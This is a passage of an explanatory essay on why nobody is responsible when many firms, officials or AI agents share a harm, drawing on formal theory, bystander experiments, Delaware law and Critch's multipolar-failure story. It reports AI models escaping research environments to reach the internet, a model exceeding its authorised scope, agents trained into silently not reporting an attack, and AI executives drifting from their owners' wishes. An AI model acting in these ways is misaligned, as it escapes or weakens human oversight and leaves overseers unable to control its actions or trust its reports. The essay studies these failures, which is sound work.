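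Braham and van Hees proved a related result with their weaker test. When a decision has at least three possible outcomes, any procedure without a dictator, someone who can force any of those outcomes, will sometimes leave a void or fragment responsibility. Responsibility is fragmented when the responsible people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In their example, three candidates for a job tie, and the chair uses a casting vote to appoint Ben. One committee member voted for Alice, who works in Ben's field, and another voted for Charlie, who works in a different one. The first shares responsibility for the choice of field but not for the choice of a man, and the second shares responsibility for the choice of a man but not for the choice of field.

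They would accept fragmented responsibility. A single decision-maker lacks the knowledge and representation that more people would bring, and a void in which nobody is responsible could let negligent managers escape blame after a disaster such as the Bhopal gas leak or the sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise. The drawback is that people can argue endlessly about who is responsible for which part. This seems tolerable when an inquiry is dividing blame for past events, but more worrying when somebody has to order nine firms to close this week.

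Neither theorem determines how to design an authority. If a third option exists, such as a partial halt, Naumov and Tao's theorem no longer holds, because a procedure can then avoid voids by giving one person the power to block each option but not to force any. Jiang and Naumov also count a void only when the outcome is harmful. By that standard, a rule requiring only one of the two signatures has no void, and a government that fears inaction more than mistaken halts might reasonably choose it.

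### Responsibility for the void itself

If nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for the fact that nobody is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls this second-order responsibility. Suppose two factories each have enough poison to kill all the fish in a river. The first dumps its poison, and then the second does too. Neither could have guaranteed that the fish survived, so neither is responsible for their deaths. But if the first had held back, the second alone would have decided whether the fish lived, and would have been responsible for killing them. The first factory is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the deaths.

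A more familiar case is a conference submission that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible; otherwise, the chair has second-order responsibility.

There can be a void at this level too, and then we can ask who is responsible for that void. Jiang and Naumov proved that when each person acts once, in a fixed order, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is always responsible at some level. Finding that person never takes more levels than there are people.

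If the twelve firms decide in turn, finding who is responsible takes many steps. The first-order void consists of every case in which at least four of the first eleven firms carry on. The second-order void consists of every case in which at least four of the first ten do, and each further level removes one more firm from the end of the order. By the eighth level, the only case left is the one in which the first four firms all carry on, which any of them could have avoided by halting. So if all twelve carry on, the first four boards have ninth-order responsibility, which seems unlikely to worry them.

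Second-order responsibility is more useful, because it applies to people who could have created a stop authority. If a minister could have appointed an official with authority over all twelve firms but didn't, she is in the same position as the conference chair. Thompson's argument about people who fail to repair a harmful structure leads to a similar conclusion. A parliament that fails to pass the necessary law is a harder case, because no member can pass it alone, so a responsibility void can arise among its members too.

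### Checking the rules for voids

A government might prefer to leave the existing rules alone and check them for voids. Jiang and Naumov showed that this is hard in general, even when each person acts only once. The checker has to establish that for *every* combination of choices that ends in harm, there *exists* a person with an action that would have prevented the harm for *every* possible choice by the people after her. These three alternating layers make the problem Π₃-complete. Checking whether several people could share responsibility is Π₂-complete, with one layer fewer. Checking for both defects together is also Π₂-complete, which makes it, surprisingly, easier than checking for voids alone. Computer scientists generally believe that none of these three problems has a fast method that works in every case.

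How much this matters in practice depends on how many firms there are and how tangled their relationships are. Twelve firms have only 4,096 combinations of choices, which a laptop could check almost instantly. A hundred firms have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. But the result is about the worst case, and a simple rule such as "any nine of twelve" can be checked by counting, however many firms there are. A production web would be harder to check, because thousands of contracts would determine which firms could replace others. For such a web, naming an official with authority over the whole web would be much easier than proving that the existing rules always leave somebody responsible.

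### What the models leave out

Under the strict test, a firm is responsible for carrying on only if halting would have guaranteed the result. Suppose the freight firm is so respected that if it halted publicly, there would be a 90% chance of eight others following. Its halt would prevent $108bn of harm on average, but under the strict test it would not be responsible for carrying on. Under the weaker test it is responsible, but so is the least influential of the twelve firms, and the test does not measure degrees of responsibility. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that they leave out people's influence on one another. This is a large omission, since persuading other directors may be the most useful thing a director can do.

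People also make decisions without knowing what will work. Naumov and Tao imagine that Bob has to draw a straw without knowing which is short. He could have drawn the other one, but it would be unfair to blame him, so they also require that he knew *how* to get the other outcome. Under this requirement, a single decision-maker who knows how to bring about either outcome is still enough to avoid voids, but is no longer necessary. An official who can close any firm but cannot tell which closures would end the harm does not meet this requirement.

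Even with this condition, the strict test ignores how much someone would have to give up to prevent the harm. Under it, OpenAI looks responsible for not ending the attack on Hugging Face, because it could have shut down all its agents. By the same reasoning, it would be responsible for every incident it could have prevented by never running agents at all. In their earlier paper, Braham and van Hees also require the alternative to be reasonable. A driver who hands his car to an armed robber is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows, because we cannot expect him to risk his life. A herder who helps to ruin a shared pasture is responsible only if he could have kept fewer animals without his family starving. They don't say where the line falls. Giving up $2bn in gains to help end $120bn of harm seems reasonable, but a customer who relies on the twelve firms for food could not reasonably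 stop buying from them.

The models also don't represent whose job it was to act. In a puzzle by the philosopher Helen Beebee, a man promises to water his friend's plant and forgets, and the plant dies. The Queen of England could have watered it too, so if we consider only what people could have done, she is as much a cause as he is. Braham and van Hees avoid this by leaving her out of the model, and they accept that this choice depends on what we already expect of people. The same choice arises with the twelve firms. Whether to include a regulator who had the legal power to halt them, but whose office had never dealt with networks of firms, depends on whether we already think halting them was part of her job.

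## Why each person waits for someone else

A regulator may have the legal power to investigate the twelve firms and still leave the job to a colleague with the same power. Suppose twelve officials in different agencies can each open an inquiry that would expose the harm, and one inquiry is enough. Each would rather open it herself than have no inquiry, but would most like someone else to do the work and face the firms' lawyers. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this kind of situation as a game and links it to diffusion of responsibility.

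### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose each official gains *b* if anyone opens an inquiry, and an official who opens one loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. The officials choose at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. Acting is better than waiting only when nobody else acts, so neither choice is always best.

An equilibrium is a pattern of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only her own. If all the officials behave alike, there is one equilibrium, in which each waits with the same probability *q*. For *n* officials it works out as follows:

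1. An official who acts ends up with *b* − *c* for certain.
2. An official who waits gets *b* unless all the others wait too, so on average she gets *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n*−1)).
3. She will leave her choice to chance only if acting and waiting are equally good. This requires *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).
4. The chance that everybody waits is *q*^*n*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

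If the cost is half of the gain, the results are:

| Officials who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 12 | 6% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% |

A single official always acts, because they gain more by acting than they lose. If one colleague has the same power, there is a 25% risk that neither uses it. Adding ten more officials raises the risk to 47%, and it never exceeds 50% however many are added. Most of the increase therefore comes from the first few people who share the power.

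In a large group, whether anyone acts depends more on the burden of acting than on the number of people. If the burden of opening an inquiry is only 5% as large as an official's gain from it, the chance that all twelve officials wait is less than 4%. If the burden is 90% as large, the chance is 89%. The gain is whatever the official herself cares about, which may be much less than the $120bn of harm to the public. The burden could include months of work and a damaged career.

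Having eleven colleagues doesn't make the officials better off on average. Each expects *b* − *c*, the same as she would get by always opening the inquiry herself. Letting all twelve volunteer and choosing one volunteer to do the work would not remove the problem either. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that the chance of nobody acting still rises with the size of the group under this arrangement.

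There are also twelve lopsided equilibria, in each of which one official acts and the other eleven wait. These are much better for everyone, since somebody always acts and only one person bears the burden. The officials would have to settle on one of the twelve, which Diekmann (1993) noted people usually cannot do without coordination. Publicly naming one official in advance would solve this without extra pay, because she would know that the others were not going to act. But if the inquiry isn't worth the burden to her, she will not open it even when nobody else can.

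Real people do somewhat better than the formula predicts. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but typically do not find that larger groups fail more often. The table therefore probably overstates the chance that a large group will fail.

### Listening to a seizure

Psychologists had found the same fall in willingness before Diekmann described his game. In 1964 newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping, an account that later researchers have questioned. The reports prompted Darley and Latané to test whether people help less when they think others could help, in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968).

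Each student sat alone in a room and talked to the other participants over an intercom. Then one of those participants, whose voice was a recording, seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Some students believed that nobody else could hear it, and others believed that one or four other people could. According to the textbook page *Bystander Apathy*, 85% of students who thought they were the only listener responded, compared with 31% of those who thought there were five. With two listeners, the rate was 62%, according to *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), which repeats the experiment with simulated people.

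The victim, however, is almost equally safe with all three groups, because the extra listeners make up for each one's reluctance. If real listeners had acted independently at these rates, the chance that nobody responded would have been 15% with one listener, 14% with two and 16% with five.

Van Rossum (2019) summarises Darley and Latané's view that the students who did nothing were, if anything, more upset than those who reported the seizure, and were torn about what to do until the moment had passed. Personality and background did little to predict who helped. So choosing caring officials may not be enough to prevent the problem.

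*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies done between the 1960s and 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of other people reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, and in some it disappeared or reversed.

An earlier experiment by Fischer and others, reported in The Psychologist, shows that danger can reduce the effect of other bystanders. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was slight, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, but only 6% of those sitting with another person did. When he was large and menacing, the figures were 44% and 40%. A serious threat is harder to dismiss, and a second person may be useful in a fight. The harm in Critch's story is more like the slight man's attack, since it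 builds slowly while the companies hand out houses and cars.

Diffusion of responsibility may not be the whole explanation, since people may also hold back for fear of looking foolish in front of others. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) found that this fear also accounts for the fall in helping as crowds grow, and that most studies have too few group sizes to tell the two explanations apart. In some situations, bystanders said afterwards that they had not expected anyone else to step in. Naming one of the twelve officials should help if each is counting on the others. But if they are afraid of raising a false alarm in front of their peers, the named official will be too, and she may need a private way to check her suspicions first.

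### Why somebody usually steps into a street fight

The best evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. In *Would I be helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander stepped in during 90.9% of the conflicts, and the average was 3.8. The odds that somebody would help rose by about 10% with each additional bystander.

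This doesn't contradict the seizure experiment, because Darley and Latané measured how likely one person is to help, while Philpot and colleagues measured how likely the victim is to get help from anyone. In Philpot's study, about 16 bystanders were present on average, and fewer than a quarter of them stepped in. Most people in a crowd that size can leave the job to others while several still help.

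The setting also made helping easier than it is in Diekmann's game. Bystanders could see the fight, see whether anyone else was acting, and join in once somebody had started. Some actions that counted as help, such as a calming gesture, took very little effort. Philpot and colleagues acknowledge that many bystanders may have been drinking, since the cameras covered nightlife districts, and that their study could not compare people in crowds with people who were alone. Earlier researchers who relied on police files or watched fights in bars had mostly found much less intervention.

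The encouraging result depends on one person being enough. Suppose each of the twelve officials independently has a 23% chance of opening an inquiry, roughly the share of bystanders who stepped in on camera. The chance that at least one inquiry opens is about 96%. Now suppose each of the twelve boards has the same independent chance of halting its firm. At least nine have to halt to end the harm, and the chance of that is about 1 in 5,000.

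### Harm that feels like somebody else's

Unlike the bystanders, the boards are being paid to take part in the harm. Economists have studied this temptation in experiments where people can earn money by doing something they think is wrong.

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech let participants choose between €10 and the life of a laboratory mouse. About 46% of those deciding alone took the money. Others bargained in pairs over a price for the mouse's life, and 72% of the sellers were willing to let it die for €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76%. Trading may have let people share the guilt, and it may have shown them that others were willing to let a mouse die. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later argued that the increase came from repeating the decision rather than from trading, so this experiment is weak evidence that markets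 themselves corrupt people.

A second experiment isolates the effect of believing that your choice makes no difference. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber put participants in groups of eight. If at least one member took the money, all eight mice died. More people took it than when each decided alone about one mouse, largely because they thought refusing was unlikely to save any mice. The twelve boards are in a similar position.

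The excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will" seems to be less effective when people already regard the act as wrong. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested it in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). When a social norm condemned the selfish choice, the possibility that someone else would make it did not lead more people to do so. Without such a norm, it did. Thompson rejected the excuse in principle, but the experiment suggests that he will have trouble persuading the freight manager, because people do not condemn carrying freight. A clear rule against continuing to operate once the network had passed some limit might therefore change what managers do, even before anyone enforced it.

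People can also shed blame by letting someone else decide. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one player choose between a fair split of money among four people and an unfair one that favoured herself and a second player, or leave the choice to the second player. The other two players could then pay to punish anyone. They punished the first player heavily if she chose the unfair split herself, but much less if she delegated and the second player chose it. Avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating. A minister who lets a panel decide whether to order a halt remains responsible under Naumov and Tao's strict test, but the public may not hold the minister responsible.

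People can also avoid responsibility by delegating to machines. Nils Köbis and colleagues, in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% reported honestly when they did it themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, more than four in five cheated. People who had to write explicit rules for the machine cheated much less. A vague instruction, such as a manager telling her system to maximise contracts, lets someone profit from a lie without asking for one.

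A machine that could step in may also make people feel less in charge. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes two online experiments by Anh Le, Thomas Burke and Andrew Bayliss, with 123 and 102 participants. Participants had to stop a growing shape before they lost points, sometimes alongside an artificial partner named Bobby. They felt less in control when Bobby could also stop the shape, but not when he could only watch. The experiments measured feelings rather than whether people left the job to Bobby, and they included no human partner for comparison. Still, they suggest that a supervisor might feel less responsible for a system that has its own safety shut-off.

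### Do AI agents wait for one another?

If AI systems made most of a network's decisions, it would matter whether they leave problems to one another as people do. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one AI agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Catching nearly every case would exceed the budget, so they had to choose between safety and cost. The team had a project manager, which split up the work, and eight coders.

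Software built by teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than software built by a single agent. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points lower or less with the two weakest models. Teams tested the finished software less often, so they found the problem less often, and they were less likely to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the difference between single agents and teams.

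The remedies are the most useful part for the twelve firms. Making one coder the safety lead, with permission to change anybody's work, helped a good deal with most models. Adding a written safety document restored the single agent's performance most reliably. Telling every coder it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap. Stop-work rules on oil rigs, which let any worker stop a job, similarly give everyone the duty, though human crews may respond differently.

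This evidence has limits. In a second task, building a news recommender, the team of Mythos Preview agents did almost as well as a single agent, and the link between waiting and harm was much weaker. All five models came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. Most importantly, the experiment compared a single agent only with teams of nine, so it cannot show whether a team of fifty would be worse.

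Training may also teach agents to keep quiet. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents trained on a reward for the whole group's performance faced pressure from planted agents to join a cyberattack. They kept refusing, but the share of runs in which any of them reported the attack to the evaluation team fell from 77% early in training to between 0% and 3% later. This happened even though, for most of the training, the agents raised the possibility of reporting in their written reasoning in nearly every run. The decline came from training rather than from adding agents, and reporting recovered in another scenario.

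Other experiments come closer to varying the number of agents, but they measure something else:

- Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, let agents pay to discover a danger facing another agent and warn it. GPT-5.6 Sol paid in 99% of cases at a low price and 4% at a high one. The groups had up to ten agents, but each agent was the only one that could warn its neighbour, so none could leave the job to somebody else.
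- *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had nine models play the volunteer's dilemma in groups of three to ten. The rate at which they broke their promises showed no trend with group size, which doesn't reveal how often the whole group failed to volunteer.
- Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that simulated peers agreed on a wrong answer. Two of the three models often gave in, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Despite the title, this is a test of conformity.
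- Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that groups of models can change their behaviour abruptly as they grow. Their agents only had to coordinate, and there was no harm to stop.

None of these studies tested how often groups of two, five and fifty AI agents fail to stop a harm that any one of them could stop alone. The results could easily differ from those for humans. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that models often failed to help one another even when they gave up nothing by helping, so an AI agent may fail to act even when no sacrifice or embarrassment deters it. Agents that run on the same model could also all fail, or all step in, far more often than independent people would.

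### From students to officials

Some of the differences between twelve officials and twelve students favour the officials. Students in the seizure experiment could not confer, whereas officials can call a meeting and agree on who will open the inquiry. Somebody has to call the meeting, which is another volunteer's dilemma, but calling it takes little effort. If that effort equals 1% of what each official would gain, the formula gives less than a 1% chance that nobody calls it. Officials also leave records, so one who ignored a warning may have to explain herself years later, while the students had little reason to expect that.

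Officials also have more reason to wait than bystanders do. A seizure is over in minutes, but an official watching a river shrink can always wait another month, and each month's delay looks harmless. She also risks more by acting. A bystander who misjudges an argument in the street is embarrassed for an evening, while an official who wrongly accuses twelve profitable firms may lose her job. The cost of acting is decisive in Diekmann's formula, and Malenfant's agents also responded strongly to price.

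The biggest difference is that officials have defined roles, and we can learn little about the effects of roles from experiments on strangers. A job can make someone act when a stranger would not, as when a police officer breaks up a fight, but it can also give them a reason to ignore whatever falls outside it. The AI coders in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had clear roles and tended to stay within them, even when they saw harm they would have dealt with if working alone. The agencies that shared oversight of drilling before the Gulf of Mexico spill had much the same problem.

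The percentages from these experiments are therefore not reliable forecasts for regulators or boards. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, because it appears both among people with no role and among AI agents with narrow roles. But the volunteer's dilemma starts only once the officials know that each of them could act. An official at a competition authority whose governing law mentions prices but not rivers may never think of herself as one of the twelve who could act.

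## Why executives, shareholders and officials each see the halt as someone else's job

A water inspector who has never thought of halting the twelve firms is doing her own job, which is about something else, rather than waiting for a colleague to halt them. The same is true of the freight firm's directors and shareholders. For each role, we can ask what it requires, what the person in it can see, what she can stop, and what she would lose by stopping it.

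| | Director of the freight firm | Shareholder in the freight firm | Official at a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Serve this company and its shareholders | None | Enforce one set of laws |
| What she can see | Her own firm's accounts and legal risks | The share price and the annual report | Whatever her agency collects on its own subject |
| What she can stop | The freight firm | Nothing alone | Breaches of her agency's laws |
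| What stopping costs her | Her firm's $2bn, and perhaps her seat | Time, for almost no effect | Blame for every shortage that follows |

### Directors answer for one company

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its judges have shaped much of the law on directors. Directors of Delaware companies owe a duty of loyalty, which means they must put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. A director of the freight firm breaks this duty if she steers a repair contract to her brother's garage at an inflated price.

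The investor James McRitchie sued the directors of Meta, the owner of Facebook, in an attempt to extend directors' duties to cover harm to the wider economy. He argued that because most shareholders own a slice of the whole market, directors should not raise Meta's profits in ways that damage shareholders' other investments. He suggested trying this first with companies large enough to affect the whole economy. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), the judge dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, a point so basic that no Delaware court had felt the need to state it. He accepted that a firm can profit by polluting if no legal mechanism makes it bear the cost, but he doubted that changing directors' duties was the right remedy. A company can, however, write a wider duty into its own charter.

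A lawyer would therefore tell the freight director that she has no duty to halt. Halting would cost her firm's shareholders $2bn, and her duty as a director does not extend to the people whose wells are running dry.

She may still be free to halt. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors decided on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that the decision served the company, so a shareholder can't overturn it just by showing that it lost money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) treats as settled that boards may choose to limit harm to outsiders, but raises the concern that the wording of the McRitchie ruling has clouded this. The board would be wise to give a reason that concerns the company, such as its reputation or the risk of lawsuits. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover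 defence that Craigslist's founders had adopted to protect the site's public-spirited culture, because they had not shown that it served shareholders.

The rule protects the board whether it halts or carries on, so directors on either side can tell themselves that the law supports them.

The closest thing in company law to a duty to notice and stop harm comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The judge said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention, though he thought few shareholders would win a suit over this. Delaware's Supreme Court later held that directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they have one and consciously ignore the reports it produces.

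Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015. The company's shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In 2019 the court let the case proceed on the basis of those allegations. The directors should have been watching for this harm to outsiders. But the claim belonged to the company, so any damages the directors paid would go to Blue Bell rather than to the victims' families.

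The Caremark duty also depends on other laws. Delaware directors may not knowingly let their company break the law, even at a profit, so a statute that barred the firms from operating past some limit would immediately become the directors' responsibility. The example has no such statute, and the freight firm's reporting system would not reveal the problem. The 10 million litres the firm takes from the river each day look harmless, and the other eleven firms report their figures to their own boards.

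### What the AI companies stopped in 2026

Leaders of AI companies have recently halted some work without a court order. In September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they did so through previously unknown flaws. It fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported. Late in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised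 scope in internal tests.

OpenAI gave something up in making these decisions, and they are evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. But in each case, as after the attack on Hugging Face, the trouble came from OpenAI's own models, on systems it controlled, and OpenAI could fix it alone. Nobody at the freight firm would ever get such a clear signal, because no single firm's trucks dried up the river.

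Anthropic's latest delay is stronger evidence of willingness to stop. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better safeguards first, and it was moving dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The announcement came 11 days after the company listed on the stock market and raised $81.3bn, so Amodei evidently did not think that new shareholders made a delay impossible. However, six weeks is a short delay, and smaller research projects continued.

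In February, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether it halts now depends partly on what rivals are doing, as with the freight manager who finds halting worthwhile only if enough other firms are likely to halt too. The company still delayed training in November, but the weaker policy had left that choice to its executives.

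In July, senior employees of several AI developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and calling on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Amodei asked for cooperation across the industry in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and went further in a second essay. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes him: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

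David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford rules that start-ups can't. The requests may be sincere and also benefit large companies. Either way, executives who can halt their own firms are saying publicly that halting the industry is the government's job. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

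Companies that coordinate a slowdown without the government take a legal risk. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement reduces the value of what subscribers pay for, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They don't object to each company slowing down on its own. The lawsuit includes Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The suit may fail because public statements of support don't amount to a contract. Still, by November lawyers were publishing advice such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks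 Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

Safety may not be much of a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that they could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. That ruling is a problem for the freight manager's best option, a promise to halt if eight other firms sign the same promise. Firms that supply one another would probably face a more lenient test than direct rivals do, but their lawyers would still tell them to be careful. As the plaintiffs read it, US antitrust law allows each board to halt alone, which would save nobody, but discourages the joint halt that would end the harm.

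OpenAI and Anthropic are also unusual in being public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. If their leaders still look to the government, an ordinary freight company's board is likely to do so sooner. We can't count on special structures to supply the missing duty either. In the Arizona State Law Journal, Weiss (2026) examined start-ups that give some control to outsiders with a public mission, with OpenAI as a leading case. He doubts they are a reliable safeguard, because the outsiders often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to founders and investors.

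### Shareholders own the firms but do not run them

The freight firm's shareholders could in theory replace the whole board, but they have no legal duty to. Under limited liability, a shareholder can lose no more than she paid for her shares, whatever damage the company does. In 1985, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel counted this as an advantage, because investors can own small pieces of many companies without watching any of them closely. It also means that hardly anybody is watching for a reason to halt.

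Suppose the freight firm is worth $20bn and one of its shareholders, a retired teacher, owns $10,000 of it. Her share of the firm's $2bn gain is $1,000. Suppose the $120bn of harm falls equally on 60 million people, including her, so she loses $2,000. She would be better off if nine firms halted, even with hers among them. But if the freight firm halts alone, she loses the $1,000 and still suffers the $2,000 of harm, so she would vote against halting alone.

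A shareholder whose stake is one of two million that size probably won't vote. Selling her shares would ease her conscience, but the buyer would own the same firm. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described this separation of ownership from control in American companies in 1932, and large investment funds have only partly reversed it.

An index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, looks like a better candidate. It might own part of all twelve firms. Halting nine of them would cost those firms $18bn and prevent $120bn of harm, so the fund's clients would gain if they bore more than 15% of that harm. A few large funds acting together might have enough votes to change the nine boards. At Meta in 2023, the five largest institutional investors held 28% of the publicly traded shares.

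Index funds have little reason to use this influence. A fund that charges 0.05% a year earns $500,000 a year from a campaign that adds $1bn to the value of its holdings, and a rival tracking the same index gets the same benefit without campaigning. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in 2019 that index funds therefore invest too little in overseeing companies and defer too much to the companies' managers. Antitrust law may also discourage the funds. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce coal output. The three firms denied it.

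At some companies, outside investors would lose a vote even if they all agreed. Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's shares but held a majority of its votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. In 2022 the board opposed a shareholder proposal for a report on how Meta's pursuit of profit might threaten the rest of its investors' portfolios.

In the fastest story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, some of the owners aren't people either. A program that has made a fortune on the stock market buys controlling stakes in many large property companies. It is unclear whom the people who live near the river would contact to persuade that shareholder.

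### Christiano's objection to Critch

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the production web story failed to account for shareholders. In comments under the story in 2021, he asked why any company would aim to maximise production if its AI systems did what its shareholders wanted. He argued that competition might force companies to produce and invest a great deal, but this would not determine who receives the proceeds. If drinking water became desperately short, a company that served its shareholders would put as much effort into finding them water as into building factories. An honest AI chief executive would also explain the situation to its board. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story must be badly misaligned, meaning they do not pursue what their owners want, and that this was the problem to fix.

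Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control without any sudden betrayal. At first the AI chief executive meets the directors regularly so that they can correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. Even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop together, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. He also thought it dangerous to treat nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since a system that is 99.99% reliable at each of a million steps will almost certainly fail at least once.

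Christiano objected that a system that keeps its owners happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. He agreed that aligned systems would not automatically be good at bargaining with one another. Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but thought that companies that ignored human values could gain a decisive advantage early on.

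Another reader suggested that they disagreed about how hard the meetings are. If a small team can check and correct the system in a couple of days, the directors are giving up something easy because of competitive pressure, and Critch is right to focus on that pressure. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the problem is the system. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for systems that can run whole companies.

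Christiano's objection is strongest late in the story, when the shareholders themselves are short of water. It is weaker against the twelve firms, because each can serve its shareholders faithfully while the harm goes on. If an AI manager asked the retired teacher whether to halt the freight firm alone, she would say no, and the manager would be right to carry on. That decision would leave out people who live by the river and own no shares. A well-aligned manager could still help by telling her plainly that she was losing $2,000 to gain $1,000 and that a joint halt would leave her better off. The manager might also help arrange one.

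Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, extended Christiano's argument to governments. The leading powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and there are few enough of them to bargain. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that an unregulated race would kill the leaders too. Critch still put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10% or more. Shulman's argument suggests that a head of government would probably want a halt eventually, but the warning would first have to get past officials who each look after part of the problem.

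### Officials enforce one law each

A legislature gives each agency responsibility for a particular subject. In the twelve-firm example, a competition authority might watch prices, a transport regulator might inspect the lorries and an environment agency might test the river. If the competition authority tried to stop the firms because wells were running dry, a court would ask which of the authority's powers covered wells.

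Under the consumer welfare standard, which American courts have applied to mergers and monopolies since the late 1970s, a competition official in Critch's story would see nothing wrong while goods are cheap. But families with dry wells would rely on water law or nuisance law rather than antitrust, so the standard doesn't explain why nobody else could act. For Critch's story to work, those routes must fail too, and the main reason he gives is that the companies have become impossible to audit.

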